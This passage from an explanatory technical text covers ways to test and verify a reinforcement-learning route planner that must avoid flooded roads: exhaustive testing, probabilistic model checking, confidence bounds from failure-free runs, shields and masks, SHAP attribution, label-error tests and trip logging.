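However, half of them would have to drive through A–G. If each of those 300 cars had an independent 0.5% chance of stalling there, the chance of at least one stalling would be about 78%, and a single stalled car could block the road for everyone behind it. With ten buses carrying the same people, the chance of at least one stalling would be about 5%, even if each bus were as likely to stall as a car.

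## How can developers inspect what the planner has learned?

A planner can avoid every flooded road because its policy responds to the flood labels, or because a mask removes the flooded roads before the policy chooses. The trips may look the same. Developers therefore need to test the whole system, with its mask, checks and fallbacks in place, to see whether vehicles stay out of water. They also need to test the policy alone to see what would happen if the mask failed.

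### Testing every trip on one flood map

On a fixed flood map with known travel times, developers can test every possible trip. A city with 1,000 junctions has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs of start and destination. If the planner always takes the highest-scoring road, and the scores depend only on the current junction, the destination and the labels, the test needs only one decision per pair, because every trip is a chain of these decisions. At one millisecond per decision, this takes about 17 minutes. The test compares each chosen segment with the flood map, then follows the chains to find trips that never arrive, such as the endless drives between S and A. If the planner samples roads at random, the test has to check every road with a probability above zero.

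The result applies only to that flood map. If the water changes over two hours, repeating the test on each minute's map would take 33 hours. If 20 segments can each be flooded or dry, there are about a million possible maps, and testing them all would take 33 years.

A mask that uses only current flood labels can be tested exhaustively, because it deals with one junction at a time. A junction with three exits has only eight combinations of flooded and dry, so testing 1,000 such junctions takes 8,000 tests. These cover every flood map, including those where every exit at a junction is closed. The tests show whether the mask blocks the right roads, but not whether vehicles reach their destinations. A look-ahead mask can't be tested this way, because it also depends on labels further away.

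### Calculating the risk when travel times vary

When travel times are random, one simulated trip per origin-destination pair is weak evidence that the planner avoids flooded roads. Probabilistic model checking calculates the chance of a violation from a model of the environment instead of estimating it from sample trips. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this for trained neural networks.

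Suppose that in Case 3 C–G floods at minute 10 instead of minute 4, and that S–A takes 2 minutes on 90% of trips and 7 minutes on the rest. The tool would check a policy that always heads for C as follows:

1. It starts at S at minute 0 and asks the policy for a road. The policy picks S–A.
2. It adds both possible results, A at minute 2 (90%) and A at minute 7 (10%).
3. It asks the policy again in each state. The policy picks A→C both times, so the vehicle reaches C at minute 5 or minute 10.
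4. From C at minute 5, the vehicle crosses C–G and arrives at minute 9. At minute 10, C–G is under water.

The probability of reaching G without entering water is therefore exactly 90%. The tool never examines B, because this policy never goes there. Skipping unreachable states saves a lot of work on larger problems. In a taxi simulation with 8,576 states, Gross and colleagues found that the trained policy could reach only 252.

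A vehicle that drives between S and B forever would satisfy the requirement "never enter a flooded segment". *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses a stricter form that also requires the vehicle to arrive. For a flood planner, this would be "with probability at least 0.99, avoid flooded segments until the vehicle reaches G".

Model checking can also locate a fault. Gross and colleagues calculated that an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake in a game had an 18% chance of falling into the water, and they traced the risk to a single position. But the method runs out of memory on large problems. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, a collision-avoidance task on a 10-by-10 grid produced a million states and took almost an hour, and the 12-by-12 version failed.

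The result also depends on what happens when the policy picks a forbidden action. Gross explains that the tool replaces such an action with the first available one in alphabetical order. The calculated probability therefore applies to the policy combined with that rule. If the real vehicle uses a different mask or fallback, developers have to build it into the model.

Developers need this calculation even when a network's choices closely match the best actions. In one of Gross's experiments, a language model edited a network's weights so that the network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the listed states, but the edited network no longer met a safety requirement about fuel reserves.

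### What a clean test run proves

When a city is too large for model checking, developers have to sample trips. Suppose a planner completes 3,000 independent simulated trips without a violation. If its real violation rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. In general, after n trips without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, so bringing it down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 such trips. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

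The trips must be independent. If the 3,000 trips consist of 100 in each of 30 storms, and a failed data feed would affect every trip in a storm, the test contains only 30 independent trials of the feed. The feed could still fail in almost one storm in ten.

Developers also learn little from typical trips about how the planner handles floods. Suppose water lies on the quickest route on 1% of trips, and the planner drives into it on 5% of those. A sample of 3,000 ordinary trips would include about 30 with water on the quickest route, and there is about a 22% chance that the sample would contain no case of the planner driving into water. If developers instead run 3,000 trips that all have water on the quickest route, they can expect about 150 such cases.

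*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of simulated worlds. If a rule applies in a fraction r of random tests, N tests all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N, so testers need to choose tests that make the rare event more common. They then need to convert the result to a rate for all trips. If 3,000 flood-affected trips show no violation, the upper limit on the violation rate for such trips is 1 in 1,000. If such trips make up 1% of all trips and the others carry no risk, the limit for all trips is 1 in 100,000.

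Developers can also search for failures. Many testing methods look for situations with a low reward, but Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a well-trained agent earns high rewards almost everywhere, so the reward gives little guidance. Their method prioritizes tests that seem likely to fail while keeping the tests varied, and it cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

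For a flood planner, good starting points for test trips are those where driving through water saves the most time. In Case 2, these include A, where the flooded road saves 11 minutes, and S, where it saves 7. The violation rate on these trips will be higher than in normal service, so developers need a separate random sample of trips to estimate the normal rate.

### Scores before masking

The simplest test of the policy alone is to record which road it ranks first before the mask applies. With the scores 2, 1 and 0 at A, the policy ranks the flooded segment A–G first, even though the masked planner never takes it.

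This record needs a comparison, because many flooded roads lead away from the destination and a policy that ignores floods would rank them low anyway. Developers should therefore run the policy twice for the same junction and destination, once with the road labelled dry and once with it labelled flooded. If the policy ranks A–G first on 80% of dry visits and 78% of flooded ones, the label makes almost no difference. A drop from 80% to 5% would mean the policy clearly responds to the label, although 5% would still be far too high without a mask.

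A poor result is unsurprising in a masked planner, because the mask prevents training from correcting the scores of masked actions. It does not count as a violation. If the network has the extra output that predicts the mask, developers can also list where its predictions differ from the true mask. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest doing this before deployment.

### Switching the mask off

Developers can let the policy drive whole trips in a simulator without its mask. This shows more than the scores do, because one wrong turn can take the vehicle to places it never visited in training. The simulator should let the trip continue after the vehicle enters water and count every entry. The test also has to choose actions the same way the real planner does. With the scores above, a planner that samples its actions enters A–G on 66.5% of its visits to A, while one that always takes the highest-scoring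 action enters it every time.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A shield calculated the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocked moves that were too risky. Some agents trained without the shield, some with it, and some with it plus a 100-point penalty for every move it blocked. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with it.

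| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Loose shield with penalty | 741 | 925 |

The agent that had trained without the shield was clearly the best when the shield was off. A developer who tested only with the shield on would miss this, because all four agents then won between 906 and 925 games. The penalty for blocked moves narrowed the gap with the shield off but didn't close it. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the penalty came too early, since it applied to moves that might lead to a collision later rather than to the collision itself. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs it afterwards, which agrees with the losses that Huang and Ontañón saw when they removed their mask.

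The gap between the two columns also shows how much of the safety comes from the safeguard. In simulations of a robot that guides blind people, a policy trained without a shield avoided collisions in 32% of runs when tested without one, and in 92% when tested with one (*Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired*, 2023). Readers given only the 92% figure could not tell how unsafe the policy was by itself.

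### Changing one label

Developers can also change a single flood label and compare the routes before and after. The mask has to stay off during this test, because otherwise it would change the route regardless of what the policy had learned. The table starts from Case 1, where only A–G is flooded and the best dry route is S-A-C-G.

| Label changed | Best dry route afterwards | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
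| A–G to dry | S-A-G | 5 |
| A→C to flooded | S-B-G | 12 |
| C–G to flooded | S-B-G | 12 |
| B–G to flooded | S-A-C-G, unchanged | 9 |

The last row detects a policy that has learned too crude a rule. For example, a policy that heads for B whenever two flood labels are present would pass the tests with A→C and C–G, but in the last row it would drive towards the flood on B–G.

The changed input should describe a situation that could occur. If the policy also receives rainfall data, its training may never have included a flooded A–G on a dry day, so its response to that input shows little about how it would behave in a real storm. Developers can first set the rainfall and the labels of neighbouring roads to match a storm, and then change only the label of A–G.

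Each such test covers a single situation, but a formal check can cover a range of inputs at once. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification. For example, developers may want to know whether the policy could rank the flooded A–G above A→C when the traffic delay on A→C is anywhere between 0 and 2 minutes. The program calculates lower and upper limits for both scores across that range. If A–G scores between −4 and −1 and A→C between 0 and 3, the policy can't rank A–G higher for any delay in the range. If the two score ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, and the program splits the delay range in two and checks each half.

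In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially. Step-wise verification also checks each decision separately. If the requirement mentioned only the road's own label, entering A→C in Case 3 would pass, even though that road leads to a dead end.

### Separating travel time from penalties

For a planner trained with penalties, developers should report the travel-time reward and the penalties separately. As the comparison of four planners in Case 1 showed, a planner can have a good average return and still send some trips through water.

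During training, too, if the average return rises from −13 to −12, the planner may have found quicker dry routes, or it may have started using flooded shortcuts whose time savings outweigh the penalty for entering water. Developers can tell which has happened by plotting travel minutes and entries into water as separate curves.

### A masked and a penalised agent on the same task

Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC*, compared a masked agent with a penalised one on a task that involves vehicles but not routes. MEC stands for multi-access edge computing, in which computers at roadside base stations process data for passing vehicles. Each vehicle on a simulated 20-kilometre road has a sensing job, which the agent either assigns to one of two to five computers or drops. A choice is invalid if the computer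 has too little free processing power, memory or disk space, or if a job that is due to move stays where it is. The reward favours an even load and nearby computers.

Both agents used proximal policy optimisation with the same network and settings, and the researchers trained each one five times. The masked agent could choose only valid computers, while the penalised agent could choose any computer but lost reward for invalid choices.

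| | Masked agent | Penalised agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training steps until the reward levelled off | about 500,000 | about 900,000 |
| Final reward per episode | about 280 | 240–250 |
| Invalid choices at the end of training | 0 | about 3% |
| Share of attribution on feasibility inputs | 0.519 ± 0.056 | 0.597 ± 0.027 |

The masked agent learned faster and earned more reward. The penalised agent's reward includes its penalties, so the gap in reward doesn't show how good its valid choices were. Invalid choices peaked near 65% of its total early in training, then fell to 3%. In this task an invalid choice only reduces the reward, and the simulation continues unchanged. The same 3% rate would be disastrous for a route planner. If it chose a flooded road at 3% of junctions, independently, 46% of trips with 20 decisions would enter water.

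Sayegh and colleagues then tested the agents in conditions outside their training. In one test they added computers while keeping the total capacity the same, so each computer had less room. The masked agent placed slightly more jobs with up to six computers, but the penalised agent did better from seven onwards because the masked agent's results dropped sharply. In another test they added vehicles. Both agents placed a smaller share of jobs as traffic grew, but the masked agent's share fell faster, and the penalised agent placed more under heavy load. They show these results as curves without stating the values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

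The masked agent placed fewer jobs in these tests, but it still made no invalid choices if the mask stayed on, as it seems to have done. A masked route planner with the same weakness would stay off flooded roads in an unfamiliar storm but complete fewer trips or take longer routes.

### What SHAP attribution measures

The last row of the table comes from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. It approximates Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payout among the members of a team. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known.

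Suppose a policy at A has two inputs, the flood label of A–G and the time of day, and the output of interest is the probability of choosing A→C. The average probability is 0.30 with neither input known, 0.80 with only the label known, 0.40 with only the time known and 0.84 with both known.

- If the label comes first, it adds 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. If it comes second, it adds 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.47.
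- The time of day adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, so its value is 0.07.

The two values add up to 0.54, the difference between 0.84 and 0.30. The label's share is 0.47 / 0.54, or 87%. Sayegh and colleagues calculated this kind of share for all inputs that decide whether a choice is valid, such as free capacity, and averaged it over many situations.

A planner with 40 inputs has about a trillion combinations of known and unknown inputs, so SHAP uses only a sample of them, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Beechey and Şimşek treat the amount of computation as the main obstacle to using exact Shapley values and propose a faster approximation in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

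### Why a high share does not prove understanding

Sayegh and colleagues interpret the penalised agent's larger share, 0.597 against 0.519, as a sign that it had learned more about the constraints. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five training runs, the difference is probably not due to chance. But the share depends on how many inputs are in each group. With five computers, 24 of the agent's 40 inputs are in the feasibility group, so an agent that gave every input equal weight would score 0.6. The penalised agent scored almost exactly that, so the difference may arise mainly because the masked agent gave these inputs less than equal weight.

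The choice of groups matters too. The feasibility group, where the agents differed most, combines each computer's capacity with its identification number, which doesn't determine whether the computer has room. Sayegh and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with other groupings.

The share also ignores the direction of the effect, which is a more basic problem. The flood label could have the same 87% share whether the policy favors flooded roads or avoids them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) makes the related point that Shapley values applied to a policy explain how inputs contribute to its decisions, but not how they contribute to its performance. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), earlier researchers had applied the method to reinforcement learning without mathematically studying what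 the explanations mean.

Shapley values are also poor at explaining why an agent chose one action over another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends counterfactuals for this, which compare what the agent did with what it would have done if something had been different. The label-change test is one such comparison, and its result is easier to interpret because the route either changes correctly or doesn't.

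The findings may not carry over to roads. A city map has thousands of flood labels, and a good planner should ignore most of them because they are irrelevant to any one trip. In Case 1, a good policy should choose the same route whether or not B–G is flooded. An invalid choice in the computing task also gains nothing, as in the strategy game described earlier, whereas a flooded shortcut makes the trip shorter. A penalised route planner could therefore respond strongly to the flood labels and still choose a flooded road because the penalty is too small.

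Even so, the study gives developers a good reason to test masked planners in storms unlike those in training. The measured fall in completed jobs is better evidence of the need for such tests than the attribution shares are.

### Tests with late, missing and false labels

All the tests so far can use correct labels. To test the system with wrong ones, the simulator has to store each road's real state separately from its label. Developers then introduce one kind of error at a time and compare the result with what a correct system would do. The table assumes a planner that finds the best permitted route, with a mask that treats "unknown" as "flooded". Where labels or forecasts arrive late, the vehicle's information shows dry roads until they do.

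| Error | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Case 1, A–G falsely labelled dry | Enters the water on A–G |
| Case 1, A→C falsely labelled flooded | S-B-G, 12 minutes |
| Case 1, label of A→C missing | S-B-G, 12 minutes |
| Case 2, labels arrive at minute 2 | Turns back at A, 16 minutes in total |
| Case 2, labels arrive at minute 3 | Has already entered A–G |
| Case 3, forecast arrives at minute 3 | Stuck at C from minute 5 |

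In the first row and the last two, a better policy couldn't have avoided the outcome with the information it had, so these results measure the data feed. If the vehicle enters water in any other row, the planner or its mask has a fault.

On a larger map, developers can raise the share of false "dry" labels step by step and record the violation rate, which may rise faster than you would expect from the average error. In Case 1, a false "dry" label on A–G opens the quickest route, so every trip from S to G uses it. A false label on a slow back street would affect hardly any trips. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* describes a similar effect, in which planners that rely on a faulty model tend to move towards places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards.

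Errors should also occur in clusters, as they do in real floods, not only at random. The best way to train may also differ. In the guide-robot simulations, the training settings that worked best with ideal sensors were not the best with noisy sensors.

Model checking can calculate the best and worst cases when a road's label is missing. Gross and colleagues did this for a taxi whose fuel gauge could not tell several levels apart. They allowed every action the policy would choose at any of those levels and calculated the lowest and highest probability of each outcome. If the label on A–G were unknown, the model checker would allow both the road the policy chooses when A–G is dry and the one it chooses when A–G is flooded. If the worst case includes driving into water, the policy is unsafe without that label unless a mask closes the road.

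### What a trip log has to record

When a vehicle enters water in service, developers need to find out which part failed. The log therefore has to record the following at every junction:

- the time, place and destination, and the versions of the map, the policy and the safety software
- the flood label of every exit, with its source, its age and the estimated depth
- the forecast in use, if there was one
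- the mask, with the reason for each closed road
- the policy's raw scores and the probabilities after masking
- the road that the planner proposed, any replacement by a check, and the road that the vehicle entered
- any fallback that took over, and who authorised it

Afterwards, developers add the real state of the road from a camera, a gauge or an inspection. Suppose a vehicle has entered A–G while it was under 40 cm of water. The log would point to different faults:

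| What the log contains | Probable fault |
| --- | --- |
| Label "dry", one minute old | Wrong measurement, or very sudden flooding |
| Label "dry", two hours old | The label should have expired |
| Label "flooded", but A–G open in the mask | Error in building the mask |
| All exits closed, each with a probability of one third | No check for an empty mask |
| A→C proposed, A–G entered | Faulty replacement or driving error |
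| Fallback "least flooded road" active | The fallback permitted the crossing |

Developers need the label's age to tell the first two faults apart. They also need the raw scores and the mask to distinguish a policy that ranked A–G first from a program that picked it at random.

The log has to cover all trips, including those without violations. Developers need the total number of trips to calculate a violation rate. The raw scores from ordinary trips also show how often the mask stopped the planner from choosing a flooded road. If this happens more often after a software update, the policy has come to depend more on the mask, even if no vehicle has entered water.

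Comparing the planner with a second one can make the log more useful. Sano and colleagues propose running a set of written rules alongside their learned policy for coastal emergencies and examining the cases where the two disagree, because either the rules have reached their limits or the policy is wrong. For a route planner, the comparison can be with the shortest-path search already used as its baseline. Developers can flag in the log any trip where the planner's route is slower than the search's by more than a set margin, so that a person can review it.
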